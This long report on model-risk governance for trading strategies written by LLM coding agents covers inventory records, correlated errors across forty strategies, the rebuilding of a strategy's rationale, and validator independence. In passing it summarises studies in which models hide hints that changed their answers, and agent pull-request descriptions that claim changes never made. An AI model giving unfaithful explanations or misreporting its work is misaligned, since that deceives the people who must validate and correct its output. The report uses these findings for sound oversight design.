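| LLM name and version | The vendor's exact version identifier, the agent software and its settings | Choosing a validator whose own tools are unlikely to share the LLM's mistakes |
| Instructions | The request, all follow-ups and any standing instructions | Establishing who chose each assumption, and comparing the code with what the developer asked for |
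| Readable files and data | Everything the agent had permission to open, with the dates the data cover | Judging whether any of the backtest data were new to the strategy |
| Variants | The number tried, the settings and result of each, and the rule for choosing one | Judging how much of the Sharpe ratio is luck |
| Human changes | The lines that a person wrote or altered, and why | Finding someone who can explain a line, and deciding which code to read most closely |
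| Patches | The date, LLM version, reason, code before and after, and approver | Confirming that the program in live trading is the approved one, and deciding whether to validate it again |

The bank should take the number of variants from the software's log of program runs. The agent's own account is less reliable because the agent may have lost the early part of a long session.

The agent's permissions are a safer record of its access to data than the list of files it opened, because the agent can get information about prices without opening the price file. If it runs a backtest that covers the final year, for example, the printed results contain information about that year's prices.

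Human changes are harder to establish. Version-control software stores each saved version of a program and attributes every line to the account that saved it. If the agent works through the developer's account, all 600 lines appear to be the developer's own. Giving the agent a separate account solves this, but the record still doesn't show whether an employee read a line before accepting it.

Only one in five banks in a 2026 benchmarking study used tools to monitor how well human checks on generative AI worked, according to WatersTechnology's *Few banks formally evaluate GenAI human-in-the-loop controls*. Some of these banks tracked how many errors reviewers detected. A trading desk could likewise record which faults its reviewers found in the agent's code, as well as the sign-off.

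All this is too much for the inventory, since one session can include hundreds of tool calls. The inventory entry can instead link to an archived log and give a hash of the approved code. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character almost certainly changes the hash. Comparing hashes therefore shows whether the code has changed since its approval.

### Model, software tool or vendor service

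The bank also needs an entry for the coding agent, which it could record as a model, a software tool or a third-party service. The choice seems to affect how much checking the agent gets. Among ProSight's respondents, 87% at least sometimes validated the AI systems they classified as models, while 60% did no validation of those they classified as non-model tools. Part of this gap probably arises because banks classify their riskier systems as models. ProSight's article also gives no sample size.

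A bank might record the agent as a model because the agent's choices affect the bank's estimates and model-risk teams already have procedures for validating and tiering models. The consultancy iason recommends that banks treat updates to prompts, data connections and safeguards as model changes, and put highly autonomous agents in higher tiers by default. A bank that followed this advice would notice when a desk rewrote the agent's standing instructions.

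A coding agent is hard to record as a model because a model entry needs a defined purpose and operating boundaries, and the same agent may write both a trading strategy and a payroll script. *The do-it-all machine* (Xiao, 2026) describes banks racing to understand the risks of such multi-purpose systems. Even if an entry gave the agent's error rate on test tasks, it would not show whether the reversal strategy contains an error.

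Recording the agent as a software tool treats it like a programmer's editor. The technology department already tracks which version each team has installed and what it can access, so two of the provenance fields are nearly complete. The agent fits most of the usual description of a non-model tool. In ProSight's survey, 72% of institutions described such tools as calculations or logic used for business purposes, 68% said the tools produce no estimates or forecasts, and about half (49%) said they contain no assumptions. A coding agent does not meet the last condition in practice, because it writes assumptions into other programs. A software register has no place to record those assumptions, the instructions or the discarded variants.

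The case for recording the coding agent as a third-party service is that the vendor controls the LLM and decides when to change or withdraw it. The 2011 guidance called for contingency plans in case a vendor's model became unavailable. A bank needs such a plan for the LLM too, since it may have to patch a strategy after the vendor has withdrawn the model that wrote it. A contract can require the vendor to give notice of new versions.

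A vendor entry is weakest on how the LLM works. Only 2% of ProSight's respondents said that vendors do very well or extremely well at describing the black-box parts of their models. 凤凰网财经's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report, cites a 2026 UK survey in which 24% of firms claimed a deep understanding of their third-party AI systems and 81% relied mainly on the vendor's assurances. A vendor entry also leaves out what the bank's own developers did with the agent.

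In ProSight's survey, the share of banks keeping a separate inventory for AI rose from 14% in 2025 to 59% in 2026. But 42% of respondents never validated the systems in that inventory, so AI systems can be listed separately and still go unchecked.

The best arrangement is probably to give the agent one inventory entry, attach the vendor contract to it, and cite that entry in the record of every strategy the agent wrote or patched. That citation matters more than the choice of inventory, because none of the three labels connects the agent to the code it produced.

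### One mistake in forty strategies

Under SR 26-2, aggregate model risk includes any factor that could harm several models at once. An LLM that writes many of a bank's strategies is one such factor. A conventional dependency map would not show the link between two strategies written by the same LLM, because they may exchange no data.

Suppose one LLM writes forty strategies, and each has a 5% chance of containing a particular serious mistake. On average, two of the forty will be faulty. If the mistakes occur independently, the chance that ten or more strategies are faulty is only about 1 in 50,000. At the other extreme, the LLM makes the mistake in all forty strategies or in none. The average is still two, but there is now a 5% chance that all forty are faulty. With $10 million in each, that would expose $400 million to the same mistake. Real cases fall between these extremes, because LLMs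 repeat errors but the requests differ.

Suppose a validator finds that the reversal strategy's backtest drops any stock with a missing price. When an exchange halts trading in a company after bad news, the simulation omits both the stock and the loss. The bank needs to find every other strategy with this fault.

The validator searches the inventory for every entry whose code was written or patched by any version of the same LLM, because an update may not have removed the habit. The search returns the 40 strategies, plus three that employees wrote and the LLM later patched. The validator then keeps the entries whose inputs include daily stock prices, which leaves 34.

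The validator runs all 34 of those programs on a small set of made-up prices in which one stock stops trading and reopens 40% lower. Any program that reports no loss on its holding in that stock has the fault. Searching for the faulty line would miss some of these programs, since the LLM can code the same mistake in different ways. If 21 programs fail, the validator adds the finding to their entries and tracks the repairs there, as the PRA expects for significant deficiencies.

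Without a field for the LLM, the bank would have to start from its entire model inventory. In Risk.net's 2026 *Model Risk* benchmarking study of 44 banks, one large US bank had between 2,500 and 4,999 models, while some model-risk teams managed only 25 to 74.

### How far firms use coding agents and record them

Coding is widely regarded as banking's first "killer use case" for generative AI, according to a Banking Exchange article on data from the research firm Evident. Banks also appear, from the same data, to be turning to OpenAI's rivals. A bank may therefore have code from several vendors' LLMs and cannot assume which one wrote a given program.

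*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), received responses from 196 banks, insurers, investment firms and other providers. Of these, 105 completed the full version, which included detailed questions about agents. Among those 105 firms, 80% had deployed AI agents, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). Coding agents and office-productivity agents were the most widely deployed types.

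Firms were much more cautious about letting agents act alone. Only 2% had deployed broadly autonomous agents, and no more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive tasks such as executing trades. 凤凰网财经, citing the Financial Times, reports that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions. These findings do not rule out AI-written strategies, because a firm that lets no agent execute trades may still trade with a program that an agent wrote.

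ProSight found agentic AI at only 11% of institutions. Its survey predates April 2026, while the UK regulators published theirs in October. The UK figure also includes agents that only support a person's decision. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how many firms let an agent write strategy code.

Risk.net's study found that a third of banks kept no logs for their generative AI models, and roughly half kept logs mainly for audits or for investigations after an incident. Only one respondent, a specialist European lender, registered and reviewed a complete record of prompts and outputs, according to WatersTechnology's *A third of banks do not maintain logs for GenAI models*. The study's question concerned AI in production. A coding session takes place before the strategy goes live, so even a bank with good production logs may have no record of how its trading code was written.

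Most banks in the study had set up AI governance committees, but ownership was fragmented, and banks were building this governance alongside model-risk management instead of within it. The AI team may therefore know about the coding agent and the model-risk team about the strategy, with no record connecting the agent to the strategy. Inventories can also go out of date, because a desk can obtain a new strategy in an afternoon. In ProSight's survey, 62% of institutions canvassed the whole enterprise for new models once a year.

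### An entry for the worked example

The entry below describes the reversal strategy on the day the agent delivers it. Some details are invented for illustration, and a real entry would give people's names as well as their job titles.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose and use | Short-term reversal trading in 200 large US stocks with up to $10 million. No actual use yet. |
| Status | Under development. |
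| Operating boundaries | These 200 stocks, in market conditions within the range of the five-year backtest. |
| Inputs and outputs | Prices, volumes, dividends, share splits and the list of eligible stocks; target positions and orders. |
| Assumptions | Stocks that fell most over the past week will recover relative to the others. The program can ignore stocks with missing prices. |
| Limitations | No live results. The agent had access to all the backtest data. |
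| Test results | Backtest Sharpe ratio of 1.4. |
| Tier | Low materiality, medium complexity: tier 3 of 4. Proposed by the desk; the validator must reassess it. |
| People | Owner: head of the equities desk. Accountable developer: the employee who made the request. Users: the desk's traders. Validator: to be appointed. |
| Validation | None yet. Due before first use, then every two years. |
| Findings and repairs | None yet. |
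| Exceptions to policy | None. |
| Coding agent | Entry 7 in the AI inventory, with the vendor contract. LLM version of 1 September 2026. |
| Instructions | Original request, follow-ups and standing instructions, in the archived session log. |
| Readable files and data | The desk's code library and all five years of market data. |
| Variants | 1,000 tried and 999 discarded. The agent kept the one with the highest Sharpe ratio. Results of all 1,000 in the run log. |
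| Human changes | None in the 600 lines of code, the tests or the model document. |
| Patches | None since delivery. Hash of the delivered code stored with the log. |
| Related entries | All other strategies that cite entry 7. |

The developer asked for a reversal strategy, but the agent chose the one-week period and how to treat missing prices. The agent gives reasons for both choices in its model document. The entry should label these reasons as the agent's explanation until the accountable developer has tested them.

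## Establishing the rationale when the developer did not do the reasoning

In its model document, the agent wrote an economic rationale for the reversal strategy, describing the profit as a reward for supplying liquidity to investors who have to sell quickly. Published research makes this plausible, but the run log shows that the agent kept this version because it had the highest Sharpe ratio of 1,000 variants. The bank needs to find out whether the liquidity explanation is true. It also needs an employee who understands the strategy well enough to take responsibility for it.

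### What the rules expect of a developer

In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC expected developers to document the theory behind a model, generally with support from published research and sound industry practice, and to explain its mathematics and approximations in detail. They called comparison with alternative theories and approaches a fundamental part of modelling. The validator had to establish that the judgment behind the design was "well informed, carefully considered" and consistent with published research.

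In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies accept that, for some models, comparing results with another model's may be more practical than evaluating the theory. But they still write that the developer's judgment influences a model's conceptual design and soundness.

A developer who accepted the agent's choice of a one-week look-back can report only that they saw no objection to it, whereas one who chose it after considering a day and a month can explain what was wrong with those alternatives. The agent did compare alternatives, but only by their past results, which are weak evidence of which theory of the market is right.

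### Naur's argument that something essential is lost

*Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) makes the strongest case for worrying about code whose developer did not do the reasoning. The computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is knowledge in the programmers' heads, and that the program's text and documents are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, meaning that someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

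Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates a programming language into instructions for a computer. Group A had written one, and group B wanted to extend it for a slightly larger language and a different machine. Group B had the annotated code, full documentation, written discussions of the design and personal advice from group A. Even so, in several major cases group B overlooked facilities that the documentation discussed at length and proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's simple structure. Group A spotted the problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but these programmers' additions had made it useless.

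In Naur's view, a programmer with the theory can do three things that nobody else can do from the documents: explain how each part of the program relates to the world, explain why each part is as it is, and see how best to change the program when the world changes. For the reversal strategy, the programmer would know what a missing price usually indicates, why the look-back is a week, and what to alter if an exchange extends its trading hours. Naur held that these abilities depend on recognizing similarities between situations, which nobody can reduce to written rules.

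In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the program still runs and produces useful results. He considered it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from the documentation alone, and thought it usually better to discard the code and let a new team solve the problem afresh.

By this standard the reversal program was already dead when it was delivered, because no person had ever held its theory. Whether the agent held one during the session makes little difference, because the agent that writes the next patch will start from the files and whatever logs the bank gives it, much as group B did.

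Naur's evidence is a few cases he had seen or heard about, involving large systems. One was an industrial monitoring program of about 200,000 lines. A person can master 600 lines much more easily. But his point about patches applies to small programs too, and trading desks patch their code often.

### The reply from vendor models

The obvious reply is that a model's soundness does not depend on how its developer arrived at it. For example, whether last week's losing stocks recover because hurried sellers pushed their prices down depends on the market, not on the developer's reasoning. A formula can therefore be sound even if someone found it by luck, or wrong even if an expert reasoned it out carefully.

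Banks already validate vendor models without access to the developer's reasoning. Where a vendor withheld the code, the 2011 guidance suggested relying more on benchmarking and on sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs slightly and watching the outputs. The bank is in a better position with the reversal strategy than with many vendor models, because it can read every line of the code and run any variation.

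However, code written by an LLM comes without the support a vendor provides, and being able to read the code does not make up for that. The Federal Reserve and OCC expected vendors to supply developmental evidence on a model's design and intended use, provide test results, disclose its limitations and keep monitoring its performance. A vendor also has staff who chose the formula and can answer a validator's questions. The company that sells the LLM knows nothing about the reversal strategy and has never promised that it works. A vendor's other customers may also find faults, but nobody else runs this program.

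The reply is right about soundness, but Naur's point about maintenance still holds. The bank needs an accountable developer who has built a theory of the strategy, and evidence that the theory fits both the market and the code. It doesn't need to recover whatever reasoning took place in the LLM. Naur warned that a revived theory may differ from the original and conflict with the program. Here it does no harm if the developer's theory differs from the agent's reasoning, and tests can reveal conflicts with the program. Naur's advice to start afresh also takes much less time to follow than it did in 1985, since an agent can write another 600 lines from a specification in an afternoon.

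### Why the LLM's own account is weak evidence

The developer could ask the agent why it used a one-week look-back. The LLM would generate an answer that fits the question, the code and whatever remains of the session, without drawing on a record of the computation that produced the choice. The answer might be correct, but the developer may be unable to tell from reading it whether it is a true account or only a plausible justification.

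Researchers test such explanations by adding something to the prompt that could change the LLM's answer, then checking whether the LLM discloses it. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues gave two LLMs multiple-choice questions with hints pointing to a particular answer. When a hint changed an LLM's answer, the researchers checked whether the LLM acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought, the working that a reasoning LLM writes before it answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to the summary in Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

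Both of those LLMs are now old. Young ran a similar experiment on 12 open-weight LLMs, whose trained parameters anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The LLMs switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% depending on the LLM. It was 53.9% when the hint was an expert's opinion, and 35.5% when it was an answer the LLM had supposedly given before.

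These rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. A different scoring method put Young's overall figure at 82.6%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's experiment, against 39% in Anthropic's, probably in part because Young's hints were more explicit. A bank therefore can't apply any of these percentages to its own agent. But a coding session is full of earlier answers and the user's opinions, the two influences that the LLMs disclosed least. If the developer mentioned that the head of the desk likes weekly signals, that remark may have determined the look-back, while the model document cites liquidity as the reason.

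Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to the user. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight LLM from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A model document is more like a final answer than like reasoning, so a bank that keeps only the document may lose the better evidence. The bank may have no choice, because commercial vendors typically do not reveal the full chain of thought.

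*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) used a different method to test more recent commercial LLMs. It altered the facts of a case to see whether the LLM's decision moved as its stated reason implied. When the stated reason was expected value (the balance of likely gains and losses), the decision moved in the predicted direction in 59% to 88% of cases, depending on the LLM. The samples were small. Some factors that substantially changed decisions did not appear in the explanations.

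There is also evidence in favour of reading the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work finding that a chain of thought tends to be faithful when the LLM needs it to do the task, although other researchers found that LLMs kept writing out reasoning long after they had reached an answer. An LLM probably needs its chain of thought more when designing a formula than when writing a paragraph to justify it afterwards.

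In coding, at least, the written reasoning seems to affect the result. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 400 sessions in which agents repaired or extended software. The reasoning contained an average of 191 checkable claims per session, and at least 9.6% of them were false. For claims about how the existing code behaved, the figure was 13.5%. The researchers traced 127 of 188 incorrect patches to false claims. When they corrected such a claim and let the agent continue, it fixed the related defect 89% of the time.

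False claims also appeared in 96.7% of the successful sessions, so finding one does not mean the code is wrong. If the bank has the agent's reasoning, the validator can use it as a list of claims to test.

### Whether the document matches the code

Checking whether a document describes the code correctly is easier than checking whether it gives the true reason for the code. Most of the evidence comes from pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program, submitted with a written description. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) studied 23,247 pull requests by five coding agents and found that 1.7% had descriptions that badly mismatched the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% to 8.7% across agents. In a sample of mismatches that the researchers classified by hand, 45.4% of the descriptions claimed changes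 the agent had not made.

The true rate could be higher, because the automatic score that Gong and colleagues used missed about 45% of the mismatches that people had identified in their validation sample. The score is based on features such as the description's length and the types of file it mentions. However, *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions resembled their code changes about as closely as human programmers' descriptions did. It also relied on automatic similarity scores, which can miss one wrong number in an otherwise accurate paragraph.

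A model document covers a whole program, so a closer parallel is an LLM describing existing code. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), 7 of the 114 features that an LLM described as present were missing from the code. Six of the seven errors came from student software and one from an established product. At a similar overall error rate, a document with 50 statements about the reversal strategy's code would contain about three false ones.

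A wrong document can also damage the code later, because agents read documents before they make changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gave two agents instruction files that conflicted with the existing code. One agent, Codex, rewrote working code to match the file in 20 of 80 runs. Adding one sentence to the instructions stopped this and made both agents follow the code in 91.4% of their choices. A bank that gives its model document to the agent as instructions should therefore state whether the code or the document prevails when they conflict, though for an approved model the safest instruction is probably to stop and ask.

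None of these studies examined whether a stated economic reason was correct. The agent's document could describe all 600 lines of code accurately and still be wrong about why the trades make money.

### How well developers understand code they did not write

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) comes closest to measuring what Naur described. Each of the 35 participants, who included students and professionals, wrote one short program alone and another with an LLM chat. The researchers then planted small errors in both programs and in a third that the participant had never seen.

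Participants found 88.5% of the errors in the code they had written themselves, 80% in the code they had produced with the LLM and 66.9% in the unfamiliar code. Adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the time they needed per error was about 33, 42 and 87 seconds respectively. So prompting an LLM and checking its answers gave people a good part of an author's understanding, at least for a single short function. But 18 of the 33 people who rated their own understanding gave both of their programs the same score, so many developers may not notice the gaps in their understanding.

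The loss was greater when an agent edited the code directly. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a small web game. Some used a coding agent, and the others used a chatbot that supplied only short generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent users built better games but scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code, even though they could review each edit and read a summary of it. Those who pasted in the task and accepted edits automatically tended to understand their code least.

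*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested how well programmers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those with AI help averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand, and Anthropic reports that the gap was widest on questions about finding errors. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked the AI about concepts scored 65% or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so some of this difference may reflect the kind of programmer who asks about concepts.

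AI can also be used to explain code, with mixed results. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), people who read code with AI help scored 3.22 out of 4 on a comprehension quiz, and those without it scored 3.23. *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) found that GitHub Copilot helped people change existing code without helping them understand it. One participant passed all 13 tests but scored 5 out of 13 for comprehension. However, *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (2025) describes an experiment in which short explanations attached to the relevant lines raised the share of correct answers from 65% with an ordinary chatbot to 90.2%.

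These experiments used small tasks and mostly students or junior programmers, and none involved a trading strategy. The bank's developer is probably in a worse position than most of the participants, because they made one request and changed none of the 600 lines. Until they have worked on the code, it is best to assume they know it about as well as a stranger would.

### Rebuilding the rationale

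A bank can have the developer build a theory of the strategy, and then check that they have one, in four steps.

**The developer should write the hypothesis and specification first.** The hypothesis should identify who loses the money that the strategy makes, why they accept the loss, and when the profit should disappear. For the reversal strategy, it might be: "Investors who must sell within days push large stocks below their value. Buyers who can wait earn the recovery. There should be little recovery when the price fell because of news about the company." The specification should then set out each rule, including what to do when a price is missing. In the worked example the code already exists, but the developer can still write both before opening the agent's document, and then ask for a new program based on them.

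**Starting from the hypothesis, the developer derives the formulas for the signal and position sizes on paper, without an LLM.** The derivation shows that purchases and short sales should be equal because differences from an average always add up to zero. But they are sure to be equal only if the program can trade every stock in the average. In the earlier three-stock example, the signals were +5, 0 and −5. Suppose the exchange halts trading in the third stock after the code has calculated the average, and the code drops that stock. The only nonzero signal left is +5, so the program puts all $10 million into the first stock and sells nothing short. A single halt would matter far less among 200 stocks, but a developer who has done the derivation knows to ask about it.

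**The developer should remove components one at a time and predict the effect.** Before each run, the developer writes down whether the profit and its volatility will rise or fall, and roughly by how much. For example, if the program did not subtract the average, it would buy nearly everything after a week in which the market fell, so the developer should predict much larger swings in its returns. If a prediction is wrong, either the developer has misunderstood the strategy or the code does something else.

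If two components do the same job, removing either one alone changes nothing, so the developer should also remove some components in pairs. The developer should not replace the original with an altered version just because it performs better, since that would only extend the agent's search. Predictions alone are also not enough. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, the agent's users did worse on every type of question except those about the effect of changing a piece of code.

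**A bank can test the document by having a third person rebuild the program from it alone.** The Federal Reserve and OCC wanted documentation detailed enough for people unfamiliar with a model to understand how it operates. The third person is a colleague who has not seen the code and works without the LLM that wrote it. The bank runs both programs on the same prices and compares their positions day by day. If the colleague's version keeps a halted stock at its last price and the original drops it, the document is missing a rule. Matching positions would show that the document records the rules, but not that anyone knows the reasons for them.

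### Tests that could refute the liquidity claim

The liquidity explanation makes predictions about when and where the strategy earns its profit. The developer should record them before looking at the results.

| If the profit is a reward for liquidity | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| It should be larger when few investors can absorb hurried sales. | Compare turbulent weeks with calm ones. | Profits are no higher in turbulent weeks. |
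| It should be larger for stocks that are harder to trade. | Sort the 200 stocks by trading volume. | The most heavily traded stocks earn the most. |
| It should be small when company news caused the price move. | Separate stocks with earnings reports or other major news that week. | Profits are just as large after news. |
| The price should take some time to recover. | Trade a day later, and use the midpoint between buying and selling prices. | The profit vanishes. |
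| Each stock should recover from its own fall. | Split the profit into its sources. | Most of it comes from some stocks following others. |

The news test helps to separate the liquidity explanation from another, that investors overreact to news and later correct themselves. Losers should recover under either explanation, but if investors overreact, they should recover after news as well as without it.

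The midpoint prices keep the backtest from treating the gap between buying and selling prices as a change in the stock's value. Suppose a stock's last trade of the week is a sale at $99.98 and the next trade is a purchase at $100.02. The recorded price has risen although the stock's value has not. A backtest that uses trade prices can count this rise as profit, but a bank that buys at the higher price and sells at the lower one would lose the difference.

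The last test in the table follows from a formula that the developer can derive. Suppose there are N stocks and each position is −(r − r̄)/N, where r is the stock's return in one week and r̄ is the average return of all the stocks. Multiplying every position by the stock's return in the following week, r′, and adding up gives:

profit = r̄ × r̄′ − (average of r × r′)

Taking expected values and collecting terms splits this into three parts:

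expected profit = −(N − 1)/N² × (sum of own covariances) + 1/N² × (sum of cross covariances) − (variance of the stocks' mean returns)

An own covariance measures how a stock's return one week relates to its return the next. It is negative when losers recover, which makes the first part a gain. A cross covariance measures how one stock's return relates to a different stock's return the next week, and it is positive when some stocks lead and others follow. The last part is always a cost, because stocks with high average returns tend to be among the winners that the strategy sells. The agent's code rescales its positions each week to use all the money available, so the split is only approximate for the actual strategy.

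The liquidity explanation requires most of the profit to come from stocks reversing their own earlier moves. Lo and MacKinlay found that a substantial share of reversal profits came instead from some stocks moving ahead of others. If the same is true here, the document's explanation is wrong, however well the strategy performed.

Five years of data may be too little for some of these tests. If the strategy returned 14% a year with a standard deviation of 10%, it made about 0.27% in an average week. The average over the 26 most turbulent weeks would also have a standard error of about 0.27%, and probably more because returns vary more in such weeks. Even if profits doubled in turbulent weeks, the difference could easily be due to chance. But the claim is about the market and not just this program, so the developer can also test it on earlier decades and other stocks, which the agent did not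 use in its search.

The outcome affects how the bank should run the strategy. A desk that believes the liquidity explanation has a reason to keep trading through a crisis, when the reward should be greatest. If the profit comes from news reaching some stocks later than others, the desk no longer has that reason. The developer would then have to remove the liquidity claim from the document and the inventory. The developer would also have to either propose another explanation with its own tests or present the strategy as a statistical pattern that nobody can yet explain. A validator could reasonably reject an unexplained pattern, or accept it only with a limit much smaller than $10 million.

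## Choosing a validator whose mistakes are independent

The inventory entry for the reversal strategy still lists the validator as "to be appointed". Suppose the bank picks an employee in the risk department who reports to a different executive from the equities desk and gains nothing if the strategy goes live. To save time, this validator asks the LLM that wrote the 600 lines of code to look for faults in them. The bank has followed the usual rules on independence, but the same LLM wrote the code to ignore stocks with missing prices, so it may not flag that as a fault.

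### Two kinds of independence

A validator is organisationally independent if they took no part in building the model, report to different managers from the developer and earn nothing extra if the bank approves it. A validator is statistically independent if the faults that the developer missed are no harder for the validator to find than any others. Organisational independence matters when a validator might be tempted to keep quiet about a fault they have seen, but it does not help with a fault that neither they nor the developer notices.

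Supervisors wrote their rules to secure organisational independence and left statistical independence to follow from it. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies want challengers to have "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity", and they warn of misaligned incentives between development and validation groups. They also say that validation quality depends on the rigour and effectiveness of the review rather than on organisational structure. A bank could take this as a reason to look beyond reporting lines. But the agencies mention shared assumptions, data and methods only as a risk across several models, not between one model's developer and its validator.

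Putting developers and validators in separate departments probably brought some variety when they relied on their own training and tools, but it brings much less when both departments use the same LLM.

### How correlation weakens a second review

Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that two reviewers miss a given fault, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The chance that both miss it is:

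P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

The first term is the chance of a joint miss if the reviewers err independently. The second comes from the definition of correlation, which is the amount by which the chance of a joint miss exceeds p₁p₂, divided by the product of the standard deviations of the two misses.

If each of two reviewers misses 20% of faults, both miss 4% of them when their misses are uncorrelated and 12% when the correlation is 0.5. At a correlation of 1, they miss the same 20%, and the second review adds nothing. If the first reviewer has left ten faults in the program, the second finds eight of them on average at zero correlation but only four at 0.5.

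In the worked example, the coding agent tested and patched its own code before delivery, so any remaining faults are ones it failed to find or did not treat as faults. A validator who uses the same LLM therefore has to look for the faults that this LLM is worst at finding.

A less accurate second reviewer can be more useful than a more accurate one if their mistakes differ more from the first reviewer's. A second reviewer who misses 35% of faults, but whose misses have a correlation of only 0.1 with the first reviewer's, would bring the share of faults that both miss down to about 9%.

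### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Engineers met this problem long before LLMs, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority answer. Engineers calculated the method's reliability by assuming that separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

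The researchers had 27 students each write a program from the same specification, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The program read simulated radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students could consult reference books but not each other. The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

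Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if the failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, although the students had worked on different computers on opposite sides of the United States and would have counted as fully independent on a bank's organisation chart.

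Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone. Another possibility was that compilers and tests remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. The second explanation would also apply to the reversal strategy, since its code has already passed the agent's tests.

The experiment used one problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. The programs had between 327 and 1,004 lines, which is small for a safety system but close to the size of the trading strategy. The researchers concluded that multiple versions may add less reliability than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the method objected, and the two researchers responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accusing them of misdescribing the work.

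### Whether different LLMs make different mistakes

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to five agent systems running 23 LLMs, which produced 48 programs that passed all 200 tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many made the same mistake of using the circle that passes through three points when they needed the smallest circle that contains them.

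Using another company's agent helped only a little. Among pairs of failing programs from different agent systems, 87 of 158 (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs (65%) from the same system. Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million to 131, even though the programs' failures were correlated.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues measured that value on 224 programming problems and twelve LLMs. Voting among five programs by different LLMs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, compared with 24% for five programs by the same LLM. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that a validator gains little by telling the desk's LLM to act as a sceptical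 reviewer. Failures were also more correlated on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of the permitted range, and a halted stock is an edge case for a trading program.

LLMs also share mistakes outside programming. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 LLMs. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two LLMs were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choice would give 33%. LLMs from the same company agreed more, but company names are not a reliable way to predict which LLMs share mistakes. One LLM from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no connection between them has been publicly stated.

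Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate LLMs made more similar errors, but in Nogueira and colleagues' programming tests, stronger LLMs made more distinctive ones. The difference may come from the tasks, so a bank should not assume that using stronger LLMs to write and validate code will make their mistakes either more or less independent.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides the most useful figure for the formula. Nine LLMs from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.39. At that correlation, two reviewers who each miss 20% of defects would both miss about 10%. Pairs from the same company had only slightly higher correlations than other pairs, at about 0.44. Together the nine votes carried as much information as two independent ones, while a rougher estimate for panels of people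 was four to six. When all nine LLMs agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli did not test code review, where the correlation could be different.

Adding more LLMs does not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 LLMs, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single LLM's 90.5%.

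### When an LLM reviews its own work

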